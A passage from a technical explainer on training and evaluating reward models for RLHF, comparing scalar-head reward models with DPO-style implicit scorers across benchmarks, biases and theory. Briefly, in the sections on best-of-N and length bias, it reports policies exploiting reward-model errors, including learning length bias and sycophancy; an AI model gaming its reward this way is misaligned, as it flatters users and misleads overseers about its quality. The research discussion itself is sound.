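| Schedule | Cosine decay | Cosine decay after a 3% warm-up |

At each step, the program uses the same model to score both completions in each of 64 pairs, averages the 64 losses and updates the weights. One epoch takes about 1,450 steps in the first recipe and 1,160 in the second. Swamy and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and repeated their experiments with three random seeds. No run took more than eight hours on data-center GPUs.

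The learning rate is the setting least likely to carry over to another model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used 10⁻⁵ for Llama 3.1 8B, five times the rate they used for a Gemma model of about the same size. For the two-billion-parameter Gemma, they used 8 × 10⁻⁶.

### One epoch or two

Lambert says reward models are most commonly trained for a single epoch because they overfit easily. This is plausible because the labels contain so little information. At one bit each, 92,900 comparisons contain less than 12 kilobytes, which a model with billions of weights can memorize. Ranking nine completions of a prompt produces 36 pairs, and each completion appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these pairs into the dataset separately, the model overfitted within a single epoch. They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaging their losses, which also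 stops prompts with many completions from dominating.

The evidence for stopping at one epoch is weaker when the pairs are more varied. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models under many settings and picked the best one for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data. Eight of the 18 winners had trained for two epochs, and several of those also did well in reinforcement learning later. Since this split is close to even, one epoch is a sensible default, and developers can use the loss on held-out comparisons to decide whether to run a second.

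### Other losses

Labelers sometimes also say how much better one completion is than the other. Llama 2's reward model training used this information by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the sigmoid, which makes the loss $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m)$. In Lambert's example, completions rated 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. With that margin, the loss for the pair with scores 1.3 and 0.4 would rise from 0.341 to 2.216 and the gradient weight from 0.289 to 0.891, because the gap of 0.9 is well below 3. Llama 3's developers dropped the margin after its benefit shrank at larger scale.

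When labelers rank several completions, the Plackett-Luce model can use the whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the labeler picks the best of all the completions, then the best of the remaining ones, and so on. With scores of 1.3, 0.4 and −0.2, the probability of ranking them in that order is $0.614\times0.646=0.396$. With two completions, Plackett-Luce is the same as Bradley-Terry. The open model Starling used a loss of this kind.

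For tasks with a checkable answer, a developer can skip comparisons and train the model to predict whether each answer is correct. The score is then an absolute measure, the probability that the answer is correct, which removes the problem of prompt offsets. But this method requires a label for each completion, and nobody can reliably label a poem as correct or incorrect. Lambert notes that none of the changes to the pairwise loss has become standard practice.

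### Held-out comparisons

The first check is held-out accuracy, which takes little compute to measure. Before training, the developer sets aside some comparisons, keeping all the pairs from any one prompt on the same side of the split. Held-out accuracy is the share of the set-aside pairs in which the chosen completion gets the higher score. The held-out loss is also worth recording because it shows whether the model is overconfident.

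A model's accuracy may be low more because labelers disagree than because the model is poor. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% for a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic. Suppose a fraction $q$ of labelers would pick the more popular completion in each pair. Two labelers then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which equals 0.63 when $q$ is about 0.755. Even a model that always picked the more popular completion would match a single labeler's choice only about 75.5% of the time, and less if some pairs are harder than others.

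Chance accuracy, 50%, is too low a baseline for judging a reward model. In open preference datasets, the longer completion was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs, according to figures that Wang, Donoway and Murfet take from Singhal and colleagues (2024). Always picking the longer completion would achieve that accuracy, so a reward model with 65% accuracy may have learned little more than to prefer longer completions.

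### Best-of-N

Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training data, but a reward model in use has to judge whatever the policy writes. Best-of-N tests this directly. The policy writes $N$ completions of a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the evaluator checks only the highest-scoring one. If a policy answers correctly 30% of the time, 16 independent attempts include at least one correct answer with probability $1-0.7^{16}$, or 99.7%. Accuracy would be 30% if the reward model selected at random and 99.7% if it selected a correct answer whenever there was one.

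Reward models that score better on held-out data are usually better at selecting completions. When Swamy and colleagues compared several kinds of reward model, including global and local ones, the ranking by held-out likelihood matched the ranking by best-of-N performance once $N$ was large. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of equal size. Malik and colleagues tested this more broadly, using 113 reward models to choose among 16 completions on seven sets of tasks in math, coding, factual questions and instruction following. They found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections.

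Plotting the results for several values of $N$ helps because accuracy can level off or fall as $N$ grows. Wang, He and colleagues found this for some reward models when they tested values up to 32 on questions with verifiable answers. With more candidates, there is a greater chance that one has a score much higher than it deserves. Reinforcement learning searches for such errors far more persistently, and the resulting problem is known as over-optimization.

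### Benchmark standings

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five, the model must give its highest score to the one correct completion out of four, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. In the sixth, a prompt might ask for a color of the rainbow, so "red" and "green" are both correct. The model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the correct ones.

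RM-Bench and JudgeBench use pairs, so guessing yields 50%. The figures below come from *Skill-RM* (2026), published in June, and from Wang, He and colleagues' comparison of September 2026:

| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM on Qwen3.5-27B | Judge | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar head | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Judge | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
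| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar head | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar head | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Scalar head | 66.5 | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |

A scalar model with eight billion parameters scored within a point of the top score on RewardBench 2 and was ahead on RM-Bench. Its advantage over the older Skywork model, which also starts from Llama 3.1 8B, seems to come mainly from data. Skywork's team selected 26 million pairs, about 350 times as many as the older public mix contains, from a pool of 40 million. A variant associated with the full pool reaches 96.0 on RM-Bench.

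Neither comparison tests the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026. Averages also hide large differences between areas. In Malik and colleagues' results, the leading Skywork model scored 98.4 on staying on topic but 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as answering without a certain letter. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, had a lower average than the Skywork model but beat it in math, 89.8 to 77.6.

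These gaps have encouraged narrower benchmarks. *LegalRewardBench* (October 2026) lists recent ones for instruction following, answers based on retrieved documents, and agents, and observes that results depend heavily on the task. A developer who wants a reward model for contracts can learn only a limited amount from a score that includes unrelated tasks.

### Length and style

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model is swayed by an answer's appearance. It presents each correct and each incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons with the same underlying content. The correct answer has a more elaborate style than the incorrect one in the Easy comparisons, the same style in the Normal ones, and a less elaborate style in the Hard ones.

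Wang, Donoway and Murfet's Gemma model scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. On Hard, where style points to the wrong answer, it did worse than chance. They then estimated how each training pair affected these three scores, reweighted the pairs and trained again. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, while Easy fell by 14.0 and Normal by 1.5. Normal compares answers in the same style, so the lack of improvement there means the new model was no better at judging content. It relied less on style, which was the aim.

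Reweighting the pairs by length alone raised Hard accuracy to 72.0% but lowered Easy accuracy to 46.3%, so the model had acquired a bias toward short answers. The more careful correction lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless questions that merely sound alarming. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which labelers had preferred a long, useful answer to a short refusal. Restoring those pairs to their normal weight brought accuracy back to 83.0%.

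In those pairs the longer answer really was better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects information in the extra words, and cites evidence that the relationship flattens beyond about 100 tokens. Its main point is that suppressing one bias redirects a policy toward others. It describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy that learned to exploit only length or only sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also became worse on the other. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds sycophancy and overconfidence even in leading reward models.

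A developer can check for length bias without a benchmark by rewriting a few hundred completions to be longer without adding content, then comparing each rewrite's score with the original's. A second version of each completion can add headings and bullet points. The two scores compared must be for the same prompt, because a correlation between length and raw score across prompts would mix the bias with the arbitrary offsets between prompts.

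### The spread of the scores

Accuracy counts how often the better completion scores higher and ignores by how much. Policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO, depend on the amounts. For one prompt, the gradient of the policy's expected score is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's completions. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of this gradient is at most the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by a factor that depends only on the policy. If all the policy's completions get nearly the same score, the gradient is nearly zero.

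A less accurate reward model can produce a much stronger gradient than a more accurate one if its scores vary more. For example, one model might score four completions, from worst to best, as 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, ordering all six pairs correctly. Another might score them 1, 0, 2 and 3, getting one pair wrong but with a standard deviation 100 times as large. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if its scores vary too little. They also showed that a reward model that works well for one policy may not work for another, because the spread of its scores depends on what the policy generates.

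Multiplying all scores by a constant would enlarge the gradient, but it would also change the balance between the score and the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. It wouldn't help a reward model whose scores vary widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others. A useful check is to sample completions from the policy about to be trained, perhaps 16 for each of several hundred prompts, and compute the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt.

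Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score is not enough to predict how well it will train a policy. They used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring ones produced poor policies, mostly those built from a different starting model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct. Mismatched training prompts also led to worse policies. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

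### When preferences go in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model uses one score per completion to predict every labeler's choices. This cannot capture the majority preferences of three labelers who rank three summaries as A, B, C, as B, C, A, and as C, A, B. Each labeler is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. A score that agreed with every majority would need $r_A>r_B>r_C>r_A$, which is impossible. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three summaries the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, with a loss of 0.693. Predicting a two-thirds probability for the majority choice in each pair would give a loss of 0.637.

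Swamy and colleagues accept this objection to their own method and regard Bradley-Terry as unreasonable for choices pooled from many raters. They point to pairwise preference models as an alternative. These models read both completions together and output the probability that people prefer the first, so their predictions don't have to fit a single ranking.

It is then less obvious which completion is best. One option is to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, a policy that always writes A loses to C in two comparisons out of three, while one that picks A, B or C at random wins exactly half its comparisons against any of them. Finding such a policy requires a different training method, and comparing 16 completions in pairs takes 120 evaluations.

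It is harder to say how often such circles occur in real data. In MultiPref, a dataset with several judgments per pair, Wang, He and colleagues found that labelers took opposite sides in 46% of cases. But people can disagree about every pair and still produce a consistent majority ranking, so this figure doesn't measure how often circles occur.

Wang, He and colleagues address the disagreement with a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each completion. Its average over six benchmark results was 66.2, against 64.3 for the scalar model that supplied its backbone, but two-thirds of the gain came from one benchmark. The range is more useful for identifying comparisons the model is more likely to get wrong. When they set aside the 30% of helpfulness comparisons with the greatest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. However, ranking completions by their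 average score still puts them in a single order, so it can't represent circular preferences.

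## Scoring the whole completion or adding up token scores

Developers can use human comparisons to train a policy in two ways. Two-stage training fits a global reward model to the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well under that model. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the policy also serves as a local reward model.

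Swamy and colleagues list academic, industrial and open-source experiments in which training on fresh samples beat direct training on a fixed dataset, even though the extra stage looks wasteful. They cite the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory: processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. A reward model contains only what it learned from the human comparisons, and the completions a policy samples later come with no new human judgments.

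### When both methods give the same policy

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies an architecture can represent, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of scoring functions the reward model can represent. The two classes match if $\mathcal{R}$ contains exactly the local scores of the policies in $\Pi$. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the classes match and optimization is exact, both methods produce the same policy.

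The proof starts with the comparisons. Direct training picks the policy $\hat\pi$ whose summed log-probabilities make the labelers' choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. Reward modeling picks the function $\hat r$ in $\mathcal{R}$ that does the same. Both searches minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function:

$$\hat r(\xi)=\sum_h\log\hat\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$$

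The next step is reinforcement learning, which here maximizes the expected score plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. If any policy were allowed, the best one would give each completion a probability proportional to the exponential of its score:

$$P^*_r(\xi\mid s_0)=\frac{\exp r(\xi)}{Z(s_0)}$$

Here $Z(s_0)$ is the sum of $\exp r$ over all completions of the prompt $s_0$. If a prompt had only three completions, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If an architecture cannot represent $P^*_r$ exactly, the best available policy is the one in $\Pi$ with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to $P^*_r$.

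When we substitute $\hat r$ into this formula, the exponential of $\hat r(\xi)$ is the probability that $\hat\pi$ gives to the completion. These probabilities already sum to one, so $Z=1$ and $P^*_{\hat r}$ is the distribution of $\hat\pi$. The closest policy to it in $\Pi$ is $\hat\pi$ itself, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct training had already found.

This argument holds for any number of comparisons, however unevenly they cover the possible completions. A second theorem covers the usual form of DPO, which uses a reference model. A penalty on the KL divergence from that model replaces the entropy term, and the optimal probabilities become proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r)$. This version also requires that the architecture can represent the best policies exactly.

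In practice, a developer builds both models from the same checkpoint and trains them on the same data, so the classes nearly match. If two-stage training still does better, the cause must be what each model can learn from limited data with imperfect optimization.

### What a token's logit has to contain

The numbers that the output head produces before the softmax are called logits. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the value of taking an action in a state, including everything that may follow. For the entropy-regularized problem above, it is

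$$Q^*_r(s_h,a_h)=\log\sum_{\xi\,\in\,\Xi\mid s_h,a_h}\exp r(\xi)$$

where the sum covers every completion that begins with the prefix $s_h$ and the token $a_h$. Applying a softmax to these values gives the optimal policy. The optimal policy's logits therefore equal its Q-values, apart from a constant for each prefix that the softmax cancels. Swamy and colleagues credit Rafailov and colleagues with the observation that a local reward model is better understood as a Q-function than as a reward.

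In the kettle example, we can treat each verdict as a single action and give a summary a score of 1 if its two verdicts agree and 0 if they don't. Either opening verdict can lead to one consistent and one contradictory summary, so each opening has a Q-value of $\log(e^1+e^0)=1.313$. The optimal policy picks each opening half the time, then closes with a matching verdict with probability 0.731. The local score of a consistent summary is $\log 0.5+\log 0.731=-1.006$, and that of a contradictory one is $\log 0.5+\log 0.269=-2.006$. These scores differ by exactly 1, as in the original reward. A local model can therefore represent a judgment about the whole summary, but its score for the opening has to account for every possible ending.

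The equivalence between rewards and policies is mathematically exact, but getting a policy from a reward takes far more computation than the reverse. To get a score from a policy, you run the model over the completion once and add up the log-probabilities. Getting the policy's Q-values takes only a logarithm. To get a policy from a reward, you have to work out how good the possible continuations of every prefix are. With four summaries, that is a short sum, but even a 48-token text has far too many possible continuations to add up, so developers approximate the answer with reinforcement learning.

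Using a reference model complicates the target further. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write the token-level target of DPO as a recursion. At the last token, $q^*$ is the reward. At earlier tokens, it is an average over what the reference model would write next:

$$q^*(s_h,a_h)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_{h+1})}\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(s_{h+1},a')}{\beta}\right)$$

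Suppose the reference model follows an opening that recommends the kettle with a matching verdict 90% of the time, but follows an opening that advises against it with a matching verdict only 50% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the targets for the two openings are $\log(0.9e+0.1)=0.935$ and $\log(0.5e+0.5)=0.620$. The local model has to learn this difference of 0.315, even though the reward applies the same rule to both openings and the difference comes entirely from the reference model's probabilities. A global model only has to learn whether the opening and the verdict agree.

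### Summaries from the same data and the same optimizer

Swamy and colleagues tested the theorem in practice with Pythia models on the Reddit summarization data. Earlier comparisons had often used DPO for direct training and PPO for the two-stage method, so a difference in results could come from either the reward model or the optimizer. Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both. In the offline version, they used DPO to train the policy on the human comparisons. In the online version, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a global reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries as if a person had compared them. The reward model started from the same checkpoint and was trained on the same human comparisons. GPT-4o then judged the trained policies' summaries of 600 test posts.

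The online policies clearly won, and they kept a lead of about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate when the researchers trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without additional human labels.

Several simpler explanations did not fit the results. Offline DPO still did worse than online training after a second epoch equalized the number of training steps. Online training also did better on a training objective computed without GPT-4o, so its advantage was not just a quirk of using GPT-4o as a judge. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed the win rate, although extra samples should have raised it if they helped mainly by making optimization easier.

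Another test is harder to reconcile with a single cause for online training's usual lead over offline DPO. The researchers replaced the human data with pairs of summaries written by the starting policy and labeled by GPT-4o. Online training from that policy then only matched offline DPO, which suggests that some of the lead comes from training on the policy's own writing. The reward model was still useful, since a further online round on top of offline DPO brought a gain.

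When the scorers were compared directly, without training a policy on their output, the global model assigned the highest likelihood to held-out human choices, followed by a local model without a reference and then the DPO scorer. Best-of-$N$ selection gave the same order for large $N$, on samples from both the starting policy and the DPO policy.

However, the local models used a learning rate ten times lower than the global models did, and batches twice as large. The researchers had found that the lower rate produced better DPO policies, but it may not produce the best scorers. Likelihood also depends on the scaling constant $\beta$, which was 0.05 for DPO and 1/53 for the reference-free model. The choice of $\beta$ affects the best-of-N results less, because multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change which completion scores highest.

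### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues attribute the lead to a generation-verification gap, meaning that for many tasks, recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a model can learn to judge routes from some examples of routes that reach the exit without passing through a wall, but to learn to walk the maze from comparisons, it needs enough of them to work out the best direction at every junction.

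The second part of their hypothesis is that neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the architecture could represent much more complicated ones. If so, reward modeling finds a fairly simple scoring function and reinforcement learning looks for a policy that is optimal for it, so the two stages search only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't optimal for any simple reward. Another theorem in the paper shows that direct training would reach the same policy as the two-stage method if it were restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, provided the models can represent the solutions exactly. The researchers know of no convenient way to impose this restriction except by training the reward model first.

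If the hypothesis is right, online training's lead over offline DPO should vanish when judging is about as hard as writing. The first of two tests used two-word summaries, with at most five tokens instead of 53. With so few decisions, the policy has little planning to learn. GPT-4o provided the comparisons, and online training improved on offline DPO by only about 1 percentage point. This agrees with the prediction, although two words also leave less room for one summary to be better than another.

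The other test kept the normal length and changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the generated one in the same order. Computing this score requires the reference summary, and anyone who has it could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement, but an additional epoch of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policies still had room to improve.

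The ROUGE-L result also has a simpler explanation. The reward model's input includes the post and the summary but not the reference, so on a new post it has to predict the overlap between summary and reference without being able to compute it. A poor reward model would produce poor training pairs however hard the summaries were to write. The test shows that a global model doesn't help when its target is hard to learn, but it doesn't establish that the cause is the relative difficulty of judging and writing.

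Reward models much smaller than the policy succeed at selecting summaries, which supports the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Under this hypothesis, the lead should also be larger on tasks that need longer planning, such as software agents' tasks, and should disappear with unlimited comparisons. On the summarization data, the lead showed no sign of shrinking as the dataset grew. The researchers infer that learning to write the best summaries directly would take far more comparisons than the dataset contains.

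### A scorer that recognizes answers it cannot write

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a local reward model can separate correct answers from incorrect ones while remaining almost unable to produce a correct one. So even if judging is easier than writing, a local model doesn't have to learn to write correct answers in order to judge them well.

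The proof constructs a new model from a reference model by multiplying the probability of every correct completion by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect ones alone, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The DPO score of a completion is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. For the same prompt, every correct completion therefore scores exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, which makes the scorer perfect. Yet the total probability of a correct completion grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

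With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produced a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model would need about 45 million. That is too many for it to be useful for writing correct answers, even though it can identify all of them.

This construction requires subtracting the reference model's log-probability. In the reference-free local model that Swamy and colleagues also tested, the score is just the completion's log-probability, so a perfect scorer would have to make every correct completion more probable than any incorrect one. That is a stronger requirement, although the correct completions could still have a low total probability if there were enough incorrect ones.

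Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. Each prompt described a network with such a cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected response in an order that did not. Both models started from Pythia-1B and ranked every training pair correctly. On new networks, the global model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the local model 99.3%. The local model produced no correct cycles when asked to write them, even for the networks it had trained on.

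This is good evidence that a local model can judge answers well even when they are hard to write. But the task suits token-by-token scoring in a way that few judgments about prose do. Both responses list every point once, so a response is wrong only if two neighboring points in the list, or the last and the first, are not connected. A local model can lower the score at the token where a connection is missing.

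### How one comparison changes the score of other texts

Razin and colleagues argue that another reason local models score completions badly is that they rely too much on the particular words in the training completions. They support this by working out how training on one comparison changes the score of a different text. To keep the math simple, they freeze the backbone, so only the scalar head $u$ or the output matrix $U$ changes.

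For a global model, let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the last hidden states of the chosen and rejected completions, and $\bar h$ that of some other text. One gradient step changes that text's score by

$$\Delta r=\eta\,g\,\langle\bar h,\;h^+-h^-\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g=1-\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, as in the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss. The words of the text affect the change only through its hidden state. If two differently worded texts with the same meaning have similar hidden states, training on one changes the other's score in the same direction.

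A local model behaves differently. Suppose the chosen answer to a question is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No". The gradient step changes only two rows of the output matrix, moving the "Yes" row in the direction of the prompt's hidden state and the "No" row in the opposite direction. The rows for "Sure" and "Never" stay the same, so the difference between their logits doesn't change. After the reference model's log-probabilities are subtracted, the two words' scores remain equal, however long training lasts.

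Razin and colleagues prove that, for any training set of one-token completions that a local and a global model can both fit perfectly, the local model's accuracy stays at exactly 0.5 on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, with ties counted as half. The global model can rank the same pairs correctly if the backbone's hidden states already place "Sure" near "Yes" and "Never" near "No".

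On longer completions, the local model can do worse than chance. Its update compares every token of the training completions with every token of the new text. Matching tokens in similar contexts push the scores in the same direction, but different tokens often push them in opposite directions, especially when either could have filled the other's place. For example, raising the probability of "recommend" at some point in a sentence lowers the probability of "endorse" there, so rewarding one summary can lower the score of another that means the same thing.

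### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

A small experiment shows how extreme this effect can be. Razin and colleagues took statements from a dataset called Persona and trained scorers to prefer responses that agreed with them. They wrote only four agreeing and four disagreeing responses for training. They then paraphrased the responses and tested the scorers again, averaging over four small language models:

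| Responses | Prompts | Global model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Original wording | New | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.0 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | New | 1.0 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of 0.02 means that the local models nearly always preferred the paraphrased disagreement. What they had learned from the original responses led them to choose wrongly on the new ones. The researchers trained all the weights in this experiment, so the effect is not limited to frozen backbones. With only eight responses to learn from, though, the models could easily have memorized the wording.

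More realistic datasets give a less one-sided result. Using six language models with one to eight billion parameters, Razin and colleagues trained scorers on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and separately on RewardMATH, which contains mathematical solutions. For UltraFeedback, the tests of wording used responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. For RewardMATH, they used mathematics problems from another benchmark. The figures are average accuracies:

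| Training data | Test data | Global model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out chat | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated chat | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out mathematics | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

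The move from RewardMATH to other mathematics problems fits the token-cue explanation very well, since the global model kept its accuracy while the local one fell almost to chance. The reworded chat is weaker evidence. The global model stayed ahead, but rewording lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, compared with only 4.4 for the local model. The local model was already well behind on ordinary held-out chat, which the researchers attribute to new responses to new prompts also using different words from the training responses.

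However, when the scorers were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, the local model was ahead by almost ten points. Razin and colleagues do not explain this result. It does not show that local models are better on unfamiliar subjects in general, because both scorers trained on mathematics were close to chance on chat and code. A developer who wants to reuse a chat-trained scorer on another subject has no good reason to assume that the global model will be better.

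They also checked two other differences between the designs. A local score depends on the hidden states of unfinished completions, which could make it less accurate, so they trained global models on the hidden states of all the intermediate tokens. They also trained local models without a reference. Neither change accounted for the gap in accuracy.

On a common scale, the difference between two completions' scores was also 11% to 61% larger on average for the global models than for the local models, including on the subjects where the global model ranked worse. A wider spread gives reinforcement learning a stronger gradient.

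### Better policies and better scorers are separate claims

Swamy and colleagues' main result is that, with the same human data, training a policy against a global reward model produced better summaries than offline DPO. Razin and colleagues measured how accurately scorers rank completions but did not train policies on those scores, so the Hamiltonian experiment does not contradict that result. The experiment is even consistent with the idea that writing is harder to learn than judging, since the local model learned to judge cycles but not to write them.

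They conflict on the narrower question of why global scorers predict held-out human choices better than local ones. Swamy and colleagues also explain this with the generation-verification gap, arguing that a local scorer has to learn the more complicated object. The Hamiltonian result contradicts this as a general rule, because writing an answer there was much harder than judging one, yet the local scorer did slightly better. Token cues explain the difference between scorers more directly, at least where the test responses resemble the training data in subject but not in wording.

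Token cues might also contribute to the difference between policies. Razin and colleagues suggest that DPO policies could be worse partly because they learn particular wordings instead of the qualities people preferred. Neither study tests this. A test would need to change how varied the wording in the training data is while keeping the difficulty of writing and judging fixed, then compare the trained policies.

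### When one of the models is too weak

A reward model is often much smaller than the policy it trains, so the assumption of matching classes can fail badly. Shi and colleagues work out what happens with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization when one class or both cannot represent the right answer. They compare the policies by their expected true reward minus the penalty for departing from the reference model:

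| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Both methods find it | DPO finds it; two-stage training may not |
| **Policy class does not** | Two-stage training finds the best available policy; DPO may not | Equal if the classes match; otherwise either can win |

If only the policy is too weak, two-stage training still learns the correct reward and then looks for the policy with the highest reward. DPO looks for the policy whose log-probabilities best fit the comparisons, and that policy may get a lower reward. If only the reward model is too weak, reinforcement learning optimizes the wrong score, while DPO avoids this error because it doesn't use the reward model.

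Shi and colleagues also analyze online DPO, but they assume true human preferences for pairs sampled during training, whereas Swamy and colleagues used labels from a reward model in the summarization experiments. These new preference labels add information, which can make online DPO better than both other methods when the classes match and neither contains the right answer. When only the policy class is too weak, online DPO still does worse than two-stage training in some cases.

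Small experiments with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large matched the table. They used an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when the same scorer was the reward model and half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO did better when the whole policy could be trained but only the head and last layer of the reward model could. It also did better when both the policy and the reward model were restricted, which the researchers attribute to their weak reward model.

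A developer rarely knows whether a model class contains the best policy. When the policy and the reward model are the same size, the token-level recursion suggests that the policy is more likely to be the weaker of the two, because its target combines the reward with everything the reference model might write next. The reward model can be the weaker one if it is very small or poorly trained.

### Rewards that depend on a few features

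With finite data, a reward model can need fewer comparisons than a policy even when both can represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues give an example in which the task is to write two tokens. Each possible text has $d$ numerical features, but only $k$ of them affect the first token's part of the reward. The reward model can therefore be fitted by searching for a solution that uses few features. The policy's target for the first token also includes the value of what may come second. That value can depend on all $d$ features, in which case the target no longer depends on only a few.

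With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of the reward model's score differences falls roughly as $k\log d/n$, while that of the DPO score falls only as $d/n$. For $d=4{,}096$ and $k=20$, the second expression is about 25 times the first. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that a good reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of the features in a frozen backbone. With $k$ in that range, the second expression is only 1.6 to 2.9 times the first, ignoring the constants that the formulas leave out.

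The faster rate also depends on an estimator that limits how many features it uses, which is hard to compute when there are many to choose from. A practical alternative, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, has an error bound of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO can do no better than $d/n$ requires at least about $d^2$ comparisons, and the practical method's bound is then larger than $d/n$. So the advantage is proven only for the estimator that is hard to compute, and ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator.

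The theorem covers only two tokens and linear models, so it illustrates a possible mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect is in a real system. In an accompanying experiment closer to practice, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once with a scalar head and once with DPO. The scalar-head model was better at scoring completions when comparisons were scarce.

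### Choosing a scorer

Downloadable models can be compared at a more useful size. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which style of answer suits a prompt. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses to the same underlying request, and prompts written so that only one response fits each prompt. In one item, a prompt for legal paperwork calls for a precise definition of armed robbery, while a prompt for a safety workshop calls for a relaxed explanation that teenagers would follow.

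Two of the tested scorers come from the Tulu 3 project and share a Llama 3.1 8B backbone. One has a scalar head, and the other was trained with DPO. The scalar model picked the better response in 62.7% of pairs and the DPO model in 55.4%, where guessing gives 50%. When choosing among all four responses, the scalar model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, where guessing gives 25%. The scalar model led in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Zhou and Li do not say whether the two models had the same training data, so their different designs may not account for the whole gap.

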